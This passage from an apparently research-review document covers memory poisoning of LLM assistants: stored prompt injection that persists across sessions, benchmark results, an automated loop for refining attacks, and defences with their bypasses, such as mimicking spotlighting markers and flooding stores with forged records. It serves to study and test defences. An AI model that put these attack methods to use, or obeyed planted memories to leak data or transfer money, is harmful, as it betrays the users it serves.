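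The data contain a milder version of this pattern. All six models stored data-theft goals less often than sabotage goals but acted on them more often once they were in memory. Gemini, for example, acted on 66.7% of the planted data-theft goals and 48.0% of the sabotage goals. If instead the same goals were easy both to store and to use, the product of the separate rates would be too low.

The researchers measured the stages separately because Claude stored so few action payloads (6.5% of 200) that following only those into later sessions would have produced very uncertain retrieval and use rates. They therefore asked each model directly to save the false memories and used the resulting wording. Even then, Claude saved only 56.5% of the action goals, so the researchers used another model's wording for the rest. Claude's 60% use rate therefore includes memories that Claude had refused to write.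 The rate is more informative about an attacker with direct access to the store than about one who must get past Claude's memory writer.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that a conditional rate from Pulipaka and colleagues' study is not an end-to-end attack rate. The study's abstract correctly gives 60–89% as the use rate among successful retrievals, but its introduction calls the same range a retrieval rate.

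A release test should include some attempts that run from the hostile document to the final action, along with a larger sample of separate tests for writing, retrieval and use. If the success rates of the three stages, multiplied together, differ greatly from the success rate of the full attempts, the tester should look at each type of goal separately.

### Errors by the model that judges success

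A language model judged whether each stored memory matched the attacker's meaning and whether each later session reflected it. In the agent sessions, it agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. If every error were a false alarm, that would add 2.5 percentage points, which is small next to GPT-5.5's 79% but could be much of Claude's 6% in unrelated sessions.

Conversations are harder to judge. The judge rated the memory's influence on a four-point scale. Its agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The researchers counted any rating above the lowest as use. By that standard, the planted memory influenced GPT-5.5 in 27.0% of all conversations, related and unrelated. Counting only the two highest ratings reduces this to 18.5%.

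A tester can measure false alarms by giving the judge transcripts from an account that never held the planted memory. Some users without a stored brand preference will still get a recommendation for that brand. When an attack aims to trigger an action, a log of the tool calls is better evidence than a judge's opinion, provided the test records where each file or message went.

### How the harness changes the write rate

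Companies keep much of their harnesses secret, so Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed the system prompts largely from leaked text. Gemini's memory tool wasn't in the leaks, so they supplied a simple one. They ran Kimi and DeepSeek in a generic set-up based on the one for GPT. For Claude, they shortened the prompt to about a tenth of its length to save money. In a check on 50 samples, the write rate was 64% with the full prompt and 62% with the short one. The similar rates are reassuring, but a sample of that size could miss a difference of several points.

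The researchers also ran models in one another's harnesses. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in its own harness but less in those built for Claude and Gemini. Claude remained fairly resistant on action goals even in more permissive harnesses, which they think may be due to its safety training. These results suggest that OpenAI could lower GPT-5.5's write rate by changing the software around the model, without retraining it.

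Changing the separate manager also had a large effect. The researchers ran the same transcripts, from conversations based on 70 documents, through five managers. Averaged over the six chat models, the write rate ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the manager to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For GPT-5.5 alone, it ranged from 11.4% to 52.9%. The main results also used Flash-Lite, so the manager rows in the write-rate table come from the most permissive of the five. A company that replaces its memory manager with a cheaper model needs to repeat the write test, even if the chat model stays the same.

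### What 24 successes out of 25 mean

The researchers then tried some attacks by hand on the companies' own websites. ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 and Claude running Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. From these numbers alone, Claude would seem as easy to poison as ChatGPT, which contradicts the laboratory results.

The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their simulations, so the 96% estimates how often a write that succeeds in the laboratory also succeeds on the real product. With 25 cases, the true rate could be as low as about 80%. The 96% isn't the share of all attacks that would succeed, because the researchers didn't test attacks on the product if they had failed in simulation.

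The live test shows that the reconstructed harnesses were realistic enough to find attacks that worked on real products. But it covers only writing to memory, and an unbiased estimate would need a random sample of all 700 pairs, including failures. ChatGPT has since changed its models and memory design, so the result describes the product as it was in spring 2026.

### GhostWriter and the meaning of 60%

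The GhostWriter attack by Torres and colleagues reached a write rate of about 98% in office assistants. The researchers wrote 16 attack scenarios and ran each one five times for every combination of five memory designs and four models, for a total of 1,600 runs. Each run began with memories from a simulated working week of 32 harmless events. The repeated runs allow for the models' randomness, but the results rest on only 16 scenarios.

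The average activation rate was about 60%, but it is unclear what that is a percentage of. Torres and colleagues describe activation in the experiment as happening "after retrieval", which would make 60% a use rate. Elsewhere they present it as the success rate of the attack's whole second phase, including retrieval. If 60% is a use rate, the attack's overall success rate for the combination of GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had a 94% retrieval rate, would be about 0.98 × 0.94 × 0.60, or 55%. For the combination with the lowest retrieval rate, 57%, the same calculation gives about 34%. If the 60% already includes retrieval, the calculation should leave out the retrieval rate.

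The attacker had also planned for the later requests. The researchers could reword a payload to resemble emails on the same topic as the target request, which makes retrieval more likely. GhostWriter's figures are therefore best compared with Pulipaka and colleagues' results for related sessions. They don't measure how often the payload would affect a user's ordinary mix of requests.

Some low activation rates had little to do with security. MemoryOS running on Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 42%, but it struggled to carry out the user's requests at all, asking for more information or calling the wrong tools. ExpeL's rates of 28–63% may instead reflect its design, which treats memories as past examples rather than established facts. To distinguish between these explanations, a tester should also record how often the assistant completes the same task without a planted memory.

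Torres and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ordinary prompt injection payload from AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks. The assistants stored it about as often as the GhostWriter payloads, but it took effect in only 0–16.7% of later sessions, partly because the assistants seldom retrieved it. A tester who took payloads from a single-session benchmark and looked only at the final score could mistake this for resistance to poisoning, even though the assistants had saved nearly everything the attacker sent.

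## Following poisoned memories over many sessions

Many prompt injection tests cover only the session in which the hostile text arrives, so they can miss an attack that fails at first but succeeds later through the chatbot's memory. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark by David Yang and colleagues at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft, is the most direct test for such delayed attacks. In one set of tests, the attack succeeded in only 4.3% of the sessions that carried it but reached later tasks in 30.1% of runs.

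### One poisoned tool result, then ordinary work

The benchmark has 155 sequences of everyday tasks, each 3 to 60 tasks long. In one, the assistant creates a calendar event for a family reunion, writes a packing list, then deletes the largest file in a drive. The tasks come from four domains: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Ninety-three sequences stay within one domain, and 31 mix all four. The other 31 repeat the mixed sequences with a long history of harmless conversations already in memory.

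Each task is a separate session. The memory system retrieves entries before the task and saves a record of the session afterwards. The researchers leave the retrieved entries out of that record, so a payload can't survive just because the system re-saves what it retrieved.

The researchers add a payload to one tool result, such as an email the assistant reads, in a single session, normally the first. After that, the assistant does ordinary work with no further interference. The attacker's goal is fixed for each domain: to make the assistant send a certain email, recommend a certain hotel, transfer $10 to a certain account, or send a direct message.

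The researchers tested five memory systems. Mem0 extracts facts, A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti builds a graph of entities and their relations, and Memora links extracted facts to the sessions they came from. Letta stores memory in several layers and includes one of them, core memory, in every session.

### Runs reached and tasks reached

Let t₀ be the session with the payload, T the last session, and zₜ equal 1 if the assistant carries out the attacker's goal in session t and 0 if it doesn't. A run is reached if zₜ = 1 in at least one session after t₀. The share of runs reached is therefore a measure of whether the attack ever comes back. The share of later tasks reached is a measure of how often it does:

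Σ zₜ / Σ (T − t₀)

Both sums cover the later sessions of all runs. Suppose two runs have ten later tasks each. If the attack takes over every task in one run and none in the other, it reaches 50% of runs and 50% of tasks. If it takes over one task in each run, it reaches 100% of runs and 10% of tasks.

Counting runs or counting tasks can change which product looks worse. With optimised payloads, the attack reached 71.0% of A-MEM runs and 50.5% of Letta runs, but it reached a slightly larger share of later tasks on Letta (46.3%, against 44.0%). That is about seven tasks in each Letta run it reached and fewer than five in each A-MEM run it reached. The run figure is more useful to a developer worried about a single large theft, and the task figure to one worried about persistently biased advice.

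### Does the first session predict the later ones?

The researchers began with simple payloads and then had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improve them. The model received the attacker's goal, a description of the memory system, and reports on whether earlier versions had failed at storage, retrieval or use. The researchers tried each version in a separate practice environment with different tasks and tool names. They kept the version that reached the largest number of later tasks, as long as the assistant still completed about as much legitimate work.

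The table gives the results for sequences within one domain, with an assistant running on GPT-5.6 Luna. "Immediate" is the share of poisoned sessions in which the attack succeeded at once.

| Memory system | Simple: immediate | Simple: later tasks | Simple: runs | Optimised: immediate | Optimised: later tasks | Optimised: runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 19.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
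| Graphiti | 23.1% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 24.2% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 25.8% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 9.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 23.1% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 24.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

With simple payloads, the immediate success rate was higher than the later rate per task for all five systems. However, the immediate rates were within about four points of each other, while the share of runs reached varied threefold. Memory is empty when the first session starts, so results from that session mainly reflect the model and can't be used to compare memory systems.

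With optimised payloads, the later success rate per task was higher than the immediate rate for every system. Comparing rates per task matters because a run has several later tasks, and an attack with more opportunities will reach more runs even if it is no more effective each time. On Graphiti, the attack succeeded immediately in 4 of 93 runs and later in 28, so in at least 24 runs it failed in the first session and succeeded afterwards. On Mem0, the same was true of at least 28 of the 37 runs the attack reached.

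Optimisation lowered Graphiti's immediate rate from 23.1% to 4.3% and Mem0's from 21.0% to 9.7%. A tester who measured only the first session would have concluded that the attacks were getting weaker. The rates fell partly because the researchers selected payloads for later reach and did not penalise a low immediate rate. A real attacker who wanted to avoid notice would have reason to choose payloads the same way.

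The gains came from different stages in Mem0 and Letta. Mem0's write rate rose from 61% to 77% with the optimised payloads. Letta already stored nearly everything, but the assistant obeyed the optimised payloads in 64% of the sessions where they were back in context, up from 24%.

A single-session test can also exaggerate the danger. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on Graphiti, the same optimised payloads succeeded immediately in 50.5% of runs but later in only 2.2%. The memory system returned the payload before 38% of later tasks, but the model almost always ignored it.

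The researchers published results for 20 combinations of four models and five memory systems. Across all 20, the correlation between immediate success and the share of runs reached is only about 0.16. The correlation within each model is higher, roughly 0.6 to 0.8, but five memory systems are too few to establish a pattern. Immediate success is therefore a poor basis for comparing products that run on different models.

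*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark, supports the same conclusion. It tested 644 cases of five kinds of attack that develop over several turns. One kind injects a hostile task into the agent's current work, and another poisons its memory so that it later complies with a request it would normally refuse. Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every injected task but failed 38.8% of the memory tests. Qwen-3 failed 93.1% of the injected-task tests and 48.0% of the memory tests. The two kinds of attack had different goals, so the gaps aren't purely an effect of memory. *AgentLAB* also reports a single success rate for each model's memory tests, which doesn't separate storing a poisoned memory from acting on it or track the attack over a series of later tasks.

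### Why one later session is not enough

Adding a second session improves the test, as MPBench and *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) both do. The latter calls the attack cross-session stored prompt injection. The name comes from stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves malicious code on a website and it runs when somebody else visits the page. By the paper's definition, an attack has to pass the writing, retrieval and use stages.

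The tests covered 486 cases on five models in shopping, travel and finance. On average, the attack succeeded in the later session in 41.9% of attempts. Planting false facts worked far more often (73.6%) than trying to change the agent's actions (35.5%) or its preferences (6.8%). The preference attacks had to override criteria the agent was already using to choose, which may explain their low success rate.

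Where the agent saved the payload also mattered. Payloads in storage that the harness always loads came back every time, while those in storage that the agent has to search came back about half the time. When a stored payload didn't return, it was usually because the agent never ran a search (79.4% of such failures). A clean second session may therefore mean only that the agent didn't search its memory, and the next request could still bring the payload back.

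In *MemoryDojo*, the optimised attack on Graphiti affected 30.1% of runs but only 9.3% of later tasks. A tester who examined one randomly chosen later task from each run would miss most of the affected runs.

### How a payload survives

*MemoryDojo* distinguishes two ways for a payload to return. In persistence, the system retrieves an entry that the poisoned session wrote. In propagation, it retrieves a different entry that contains the payload because a later session created or altered it. For example, an assistant might retrieve an instruction to transfer $10 and obey it. The memory system then saves a record of that session, including the transfer. The next time, the assistant may find both the original instruction and what looks like a precedent for following it.

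Of the sessions that retrieved poisoned entries, between 18% and 40% retrieved at least one such copy when the payloads were simple, depending on the memory system, and 37% to 63% did when the payloads were optimised. Sessions that retrieved only copies were less common, at most 17.5%. The researchers suggest that several poisoned entries reinforce one another and make the instruction look established. That is plausible, but an attack that works more often also leaves more records, so the copies could be a result of success as much as a cause.

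The way the system processes memories can keep a payload out of context or let it back in. In one Graphiti run, the graph stored the payload word for word, but the search returned only facts about relations, which did not include it. In Memora, a search may return a harmless fact that links to the session it came from, which brings in the poisoned text of that session. A tester who checked only the direct search results would miss the payload.

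### What an empty test account can show

Most of these runs started with an empty memory, as a new user's account would. In other runs, the researchers imitated an established user by loading about 50 harmless conversations (some 500 messages) before the mixed sequences began. The *Trojan Hippo* tests instead placed the harmless sessions after the payload. Each figure in the table comes from 124 runs, which cover 31 sequences with four attacker goals each.

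| Memory system | Later sessions that retrieved poison: empty start | With history | Runs reached: empty start | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 37.9% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Systems that already held a history of harmless memories stored the payloads about as often as systems that started empty, but the harmless memories competed with the payloads for a place in context. The history made the most difference to Letta. When Letta started empty, payloads could become fixed in the core memory that it loads into every session, and the attack still succeeded in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, when its success rate on the other four systems had declined. When Letta started with a history, payloads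 mostly didn't become fixed there. The researchers think existing memories may affect what Letta promotes to core memory and how it summarises new material.

No attack succeeded in the 124 Letta runs, but that is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.4%, or more if runs that share a task sequence tend to fail together. The researchers also optimised the payloads on runs that began with fresh memory. Nobody tried to adapt them to a full Letta store, so a developer can't infer from this result what a determined attacker could do to an established user.

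A milder version of the same test placed the payload halfway through a sequence. In single-domain sequences, the payload reached 6.7% of later tasks in Letta, down from 46.3%, and 25.0% in Mem0, up from 21.0%.

The attack rate depends on the later tasks as well as the history. In the mixed sequences that began with empty memory, the attack on A-MEM reached 22.3% of later tasks in the domain the payload targeted and 3.5% of those in other domains. The other four systems showed similar gaps. A test account used only for banking will overstate how often a banking payload affects someone who also uses the assistant for travel and email.

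An empty account can therefore show whether an assistant stores a payload and whether that payload can change later behaviour. It is also a fair model of a user's first weeks. But testers can't use it to estimate the rate for someone with a year of memories, or to rank products for such users. In the mixed sequences, Letta had the highest share of later tasks reached when accounts started empty and the lowest when they had a history. An empty account isn't always the worst case, either. In the sleeper memory poisoning tests, Gemini with a separate memory manager stored more false memories when the store already held some. Testers need both kinds of account and should revise the payloads against each.

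### Whether removing the entry ends the effect

Once someone finds a poisoned memory, the assistant or its user has to repair the store. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) follows the same false memory through storage, use and repair. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues behind *AgentPoison*.) The benchmark has 310 cases, run on 24 combinations of two agent harnesses, four memory designs and three models.

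In one example, a supplier's document gives payment instructions that are valid until June 30. The agent saves the payment details without the expiry date and could later pay an invoice into an obsolete account. An attack counted as harmful only if it left evidence outside the conversation, such as a record on a simulated company server.

On average, the false memory was stored in 84.2% of cases. The agent recalled it in 76.1%, let it influence a later task in 53.7%, and caused the specified harm in 50.3%. The largest drop came between recalling the memory and acting on it. The 84.2% figure is weak evidence of how easily an outsider could write to memory, because the hostile content arrived as a user message in 135 of the 310 cases. In the one case the paper describes in full, the agent's task includes an instruction to save the harmful exception.

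For the repair test, the researchers restored a copy of the poisoned store and asked the agent to check its memory against trusted files, deleting or correcting only what it confirmed to be unsafe. Agents removed or neutralised the false memory in 86.3% of poisoned cases. They also kept every required legitimate memory in 56.1% of cases, but in the other 30.2% they lost something the user needed. An agent that wiped the whole store would get a perfect score on a test that counted only removals.

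The harness made a large difference here too. With A-MEM and GPT-5.5, repair succeeded fully in 93.3% of poisoned cases on OpenClaw and 24.0% on Hermes. The agents had trusted files for comparison, but if a web page has planted a false brand preference, there may be no such file, and only the user can say that the preference is wrong.

*MemSecBench* does not show whether repairing the memory store stops the harm. Chen and colleagues tested harm and repair on separate copies of the store and judged repair by inspecting the entries, so they never repeated the harmful task after the repair. The repair also began from the store as it stood just after the attack, before further sessions could copy the poisoned memory. In *MemoryDojo*, by contrast, more than half of the poisoned retrievals on A-MEM, Letta and Memora included a copy of the poisoned memory once the payloads had been optimised. Deleting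 the original would have left those copies in place.

Deleted information can also remain in summaries and user profiles, as in MemoryOS, and *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) adds embeddings and cached observations. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* warns that these remnants can make contamination reappear after an apparent clean-up.

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) tested deletion while an agent still had work in progress. Removing the stored record made no difference, because the information remained in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache. A more selective method that rebuilt only the affected parts prevented leaks as well as a full reset did, with about a ninth of the recomputation, but it needed provenance data to identify what had come from the deleted record. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) similarly treats repair as a cascade, in which the system may have to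 fix some derived entries before it can release others. This work identifies the places a tester should check, but none of it shows how often a deleted attack returns.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that telling the assistant to forget something, as many users would, changes nothing in the store of most memory systems. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem0 scored 8.5 for carrying out these requests. A-MEM was a partial exception at 33.0, because it can rewrite a related note when the request arrives, though it can't delete one. A basic search over past conversations can't delete anything, so it stores the request alongside the information the user wanted removed.

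To test repair, a tester can extend the earlier deletion check by first running ordinary tasks long enough for copies of the payload to form. In one duplicate of the account, the tester then asks the assistant to forget the entry, and in another, removes it through the memory settings. The tester repeats the task that caused harm in several new sessions of each duplicate to see whether the repair worked, and asks a few questions about the user's real preferences to see whether the repair erased any of them.

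## Testing defences for security and usefulness

A defence against memory poisoning has to stop attacks while still letting ordinary work succeed. An assistant that refuses to save anything would block all memory poisoning, but its memory feature would be useless. The attacks used in testing also have to be adaptive, meaning that testers revise them in response to the defence. Otherwise, a filter that recognises only the ten known payloads in a test would get a perfect score, even if an eleventh could get past it.

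### Searching for attacks automatically

Revising attacks by hand takes time and skill, and the work starts again with every new memory design or defence. Pulipaka and colleagues and Piet and colleagues both used a program instead, as *MemoryDojo* did. In outline, the search works like this:

1. A language model proposes versions of the hostile document or email.
2. The program runs each version against a test copy of the assistant. To adapt the attack to a defence, the tester switches the defence on at this step.
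3. The program checks whether the attack worked, and a language model explains what went wrong if it didn't.
4. The attacking model uses the explanations to write new versions. The loop continues until an attack works well enough or the budget runs out.
5. The tester freezes the best version and tries it on cases that the search never used.

The explanations matter because a failure alone doesn't show what to change. The assistant may have ignored the payload, treated it as untrusted, or saved it in a garbled form, and each problem needs a different revision. The program used by Piet and colleagues also keeps candidates that differ in length and wording, so that the search doesn't narrow to the first promising idea.

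The last step guards against an attack that works only because it suits the practice case, for example by mentioning the practice user's bank. Pulipaka and colleagues also narrowed their candidates in stages. About 200 rounds of search produced 30 promising templates, which they cut to ten using one set of practice documents, then to a single template using a second set.

### Hardened prompts against a revised attack

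Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that work through the assistant's prompt:

- Simple hardening adds instructions to the system prompt that tell the assistant not to save memories at the request of outside content.
- Optimised hardening refines those instructions with GEPA, a method for improving prompts automatically.
- Spotlighting puts markers around outside content and reminds the assistant not to form memories from anything between them.
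- The fourth defence combines simple hardening with spotlighting.

They tested each defence against their original attack, developed with no defence present, and against a revised version from a second search with the defence switched on. The table gives write rates, as percentages, for behaviour goals when the model saves its own memories. Each cell shows the rate for the original attack, then the rate for the revised one.

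| Model | Simple hardening | Optimised hardening | Spotlighting | Hardening and spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
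| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

Optimised hardening on Kimi is the clearest case for adaptive testing. The defence cut the write rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the revised attack raised it to 64.6%. DeepSeek's rate also rose sharply, although the paper reports the figure inconsistently, as 21.8% in its text and 25.2% in both of its tables.

Revising the attack can also change which defence looks best. On GPT-5.5, optimised hardening did slightly better than the combined defence against the original attack (1.2% versus 1.8%) but much worse against the revised one (15.2% versus 2.6%). A developer who tested only the original attack might have chosen the weaker defence.

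No defence was best on every model. The combined defence worked on Kimi but let through more than half of the attacks on DeepSeek, where optimised hardening did better. Gemini stored 88.6% of the payloads without a defence and none once its system prompt included the simple instructions, but the same instructions barely affected GPT-5.4. Developers therefore have to repeat the test when they move a defence to a new model.

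The zeros for Claude and Gemini, each from 500 cases, are good evidence of security against these two attacks but weaker evidence of security against a determined attacker. Both searches ran against the small model GLM-4.7-Flash, so nobody had revised an attack based on how Claude or Gemini responded. In seven of the 24 cells, the revised attack did worse than the original, which suggests that the search was far from finding the best attack for each model. An attacker could use whichever version works better, so the tester should report the higher of the two rates.

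The search produced text that imitated the spotlighting defence's markers, making it unclear where the untrusted text ended. This raised the write rate on GPT-5.4 from 69.6% to 84.0%. Markers that change unpredictably with each document would presumably be harder to imitate.

Pulipaka and colleagues also checked whether the two hardening prompts interfered with normal use. All the models still saved memories at high rates when users directly asked them to. This is reassuring, but it covers only one kind of request. A user might also upload an itinerary and ask the assistant to remember the flight times, which means saving a memory from outside content. Under spotlighting, the assistant is told not to do this, so a test of spotlighting needs many such requests.

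The researchers also studied ways of detecting hostile documents. One was a language model that scans each document and tries to remove the payload before the assistant reads it. Another was a set of small classifiers, called probes, that examine a model's internal activity. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.95 after training on as few as 125 documents. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hostile document scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

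A detector with a high AUROC can still block many more harmless documents than hostile ones. If one document in 10,000 is hostile, a detector that catches every hostile document but also flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack. A usefulness test for a detector therefore needs a large set of harmless documents, including some that legitimately discuss memory settings or give instructions.

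### Blocking one step of the attack

Piet and colleagues tested defences that change what the memory system and tools are allowed to do. Their *Trojan Hippo* attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the payload, retrieves it later and emails the user's details to the attacker, so blocking any one of these steps stops it.

Two of the defences try to prevent the write. The first stores only what the user typed, not the assistant's replies or tool results. The second blocks all writes to memory for the rest of a session once the assistant has read the inbox.

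The third defence limits each stored entry to 80 characters, less than a fifth of the average length of the successful emails the researchers sampled. A longer payload gets cut off or split, so the assistant may retrieve the part about tax without the part about sending an email.

The fourth defence tracks untrusted information and blocks the final step. The harness labels a session as tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory. It puts the same label on everything the assistant saves afterwards in that session, and blocks the tools that send email while the session is tainted.

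The table gives attack success rates on Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 80–100% of cases with these memory designs.

| Defence | Step it targets | Saved list | Mem0 | Search over past conversations | History in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store only user messages | Writing | not applicable | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| No writes after reading email | Writing | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
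| 80-character limit | Retrieval | 85% | 20% | 30% | not applicable |
| Track untrusted information | Sending | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These results are for adaptive attacks, because the researchers searched for a new email for each defence. The 80-character limit made no difference on the saved list, because the researchers found payloads short enough to fit. With the same limit on conversation search, attacks succeeded in six of 20 cases (30%). All six involved finance, health or identity documents. No attacks involving tax or legal matters succeeded, but each topic had its own search, and those two searches may simply have stopped too soon.

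The other low figures also come from small samples, and no successes in 20 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The one success in 20 may not be a failure of the defence, because the attacker's email was still in the inbox and the assistant could have read it again.

The 0% for tracking untrusted information rests on a proof as well as on the 20 cases. The assistant must read the inbox before it can store the payload, so the payload always carries the tainted label. Retrieving it taints the later session, and the harness blocks every email from a tainted session. This holds however the model responds, so a cleverer payload won't help the attacker.

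The proof holds only if the developer has listed every tool that can bring in untrusted text and every tool that can send data out. If web search were missing from the list of tools that can send data out, for example, private details could leak through search queries. The defence also does not remove the payload, so a planted brand preference could still bias the assistant's advice.

### What an average score hides

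Piet and colleagues gave the assistant seven kinds of harmless task to measure how much these defences reduce its usefulness. Researchers usually report a single average, which can make two very different defences look the same.

Suppose an assistant handles four kinds of task. With one defence, it completes 75% of each kind. With another, it completes 100% of three kinds and none of the fourth. The mean completion rate across the four kinds is 75% in both cases, but with the second defence, something users relied on has stopped working entirely.

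The harmonic mean reveals the difference. For n scores it is

n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

and it counts as zero if any score is zero. A very low score has a very large reciprocal, so it pulls the whole result down. The harmonic mean in the example is 75% for the first defence and 0% for the second.

The next table shows the share of each kind of task that Gemini completed when its memory searched past conversations.

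| Kind of task | No defence | Only user messages | No writes after email | 80-character limit | Track untrusted information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall what the user said | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall it after a very long gap | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall the assistant's own suggestions | 95% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Recall details from a session that read email | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
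| Send a reply that the user dictates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reply using details from a session that read email | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Reply using details from other earlier sessions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 99% | 89% | 71% | 89% | 71% |
| **Harmonic mean** | 99% | 70% | 0% | 88% | 0% |

Storing only user messages and limiting entries to 80 characters have the same arithmetic mean, 89%. Their harmonic means differ, at 70% and 88%, because the first defence makes the assistant forget most of its own suggestions, while the second slightly lowers several scores. Tracking untrusted information has an arithmetic mean of 71%, but the assistant can no longer read an email and then send the reply its user has just dictated.

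In the last column, the assistant's 100% score for replying with details from other sessions looks too high. This task should also involve reading the inbox and then sending an email, and the paper predicts that the tracking defence will block it. The test cases may not have required both actions in one session. If the true score is zero, the arithmetic mean falls from 71% to about 56%.

The harmonic mean falls to zero when one kind of task fails completely, and it stays there however many others fail. When Gemini kept its history in context, it could not recall anything after a very long gap even with no defence, so its harmonic mean was already zero and could not show any loss of usefulness from adding one. A tester should use the harmonic mean as a warning and publish the score for each kind of task beside it.

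How much a lost task matters depends on how often people need it. Piet and colleagues looked for data on what users ask email assistants with memory to do, but found none that would let them weight tasks realistically, so they made up weights for three user profiles. For a user who mostly wants the assistant to remember things, the defence that stops writes after reading email scores about 91%, and tracking untrusted information scores 90%. For a user who mostly handles email, both fall to about 72%, while storing only user messages scores about 90%. A company with an existing product could replace the invented weights with its own usage data.

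### Screening memories and comparing them

Torres and colleagues designed AM-Sentry to defend against their own attack, GhostWriter. AM-Sentry has a policy for what the assistant may save, with three levels of strictness, and an optional screen that reviews each retrieved memory and removes any that contain hidden instructions. The researchers tested all six configurations for attack success and for the assistant's recall and performance on office tasks. They report that successful attacks fell dramatically, with little loss of usefulness.

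That result is weak evidence about an adaptive attacker, because GhostWriter rewords its payloads only to make retrieval more likely and doesn't use AM-Sentry's decisions to improve the next version. An adaptive test would run the search loop with the policy and the screen on, and would start with payloads that contain no instruction, such as GhostWriter's false change of address for a coworker. A screen that looks for hidden instructions might well let that through. A stricter one might also reject real changes of address, so the usefulness test should include some.

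A-MemGuard, a defence published in 2025, works out the reasoning that each retrieved memory would support and looks for any that departs from the consensus. According to *MemSentry* (2026), A-MemGuard also stores the failures it detects as lessons, so that the assistant doesn't repeat them. Piet and colleagues cite a reduction of more than 95% in attack success.

A consensus check protects the assistant only while most of the retrieved memories are genuine. One false record among five stands out, but if the attacker has planted enough copies to supply three of the five, the genuine records look like the outliers. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack called FARMA that exploits this by flooding the store with forged records that agree with each other. It reports that A-MemGuard stops attacks that plant few records but fails against FARMA.

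*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) implemented one defence that looks for unusual entries, as A-MemGuard does, and another that cryptographically signs each entry to show who wrote it. Both failed when the attacker had taken over a component that was allowed to write to memory, such as a plugin, because the forged entries looked normal and carried valid signatures. Signatures would have a similar problem with a hostile email, because the assistant's own memory writer would sign the payload when storing it.

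Both papers propose rival defences, which gave the researchers an incentive to find an attack that older defences couldn't stop. Even so, the objection to consensus follows from how the method works, and a tester can check it by planting one forged record, then five, then 20. A-MemGuard is also less widely useful than its results suggest. Torres and colleagues point out that it doesn't suit simple facts, such as a coworker's email address, because they come with no reasoning to compare. Much of what a consumer chatbot stores is of this kind.

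### Whether testers know too much

A developer might object that these tests are unfair because the search program has access to how the defence works and receives the result of every attempt, whereas a real attacker sends an email and usually hears nothing back. Piet and colleagues accept that their simulated attacker is strong. They disclose the system prompt, the memory design and the tools to it, but not the model's weights. They assume that a real attacker's only feedback would be the arrival of stolen data.

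They reply that a defence that holds against a well-informed attacker should also hold against a less informed one, and that an attacker can learn a great deal about a public product by building a similar assistant and probing it. With a consumer chatbot, the attacker may not even need to build one, because anyone can open an account, give the chatbot hostile documents, look at what it saved, and try again before approaching a victim.

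The objection is stronger for an assistant that a company uses only internally, with a system prompt that outsiders never see. A provider might also notice and suspend an account that keeps testing attacks. In such cases the tester can report both rates, as Pulipaka and colleagues did. The original attack represents an attacker who hasn't seen the defence, and the revised attack represents one who has. Neither rate predicts how many attacks will happen, since that also depends on how many people try.

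In other ways the simulated attackers were weak, because Piet and colleagues gave each search a single practice case and Pulipaka and colleagues searched against a small stand-in model.

### The cost of searching against a large model

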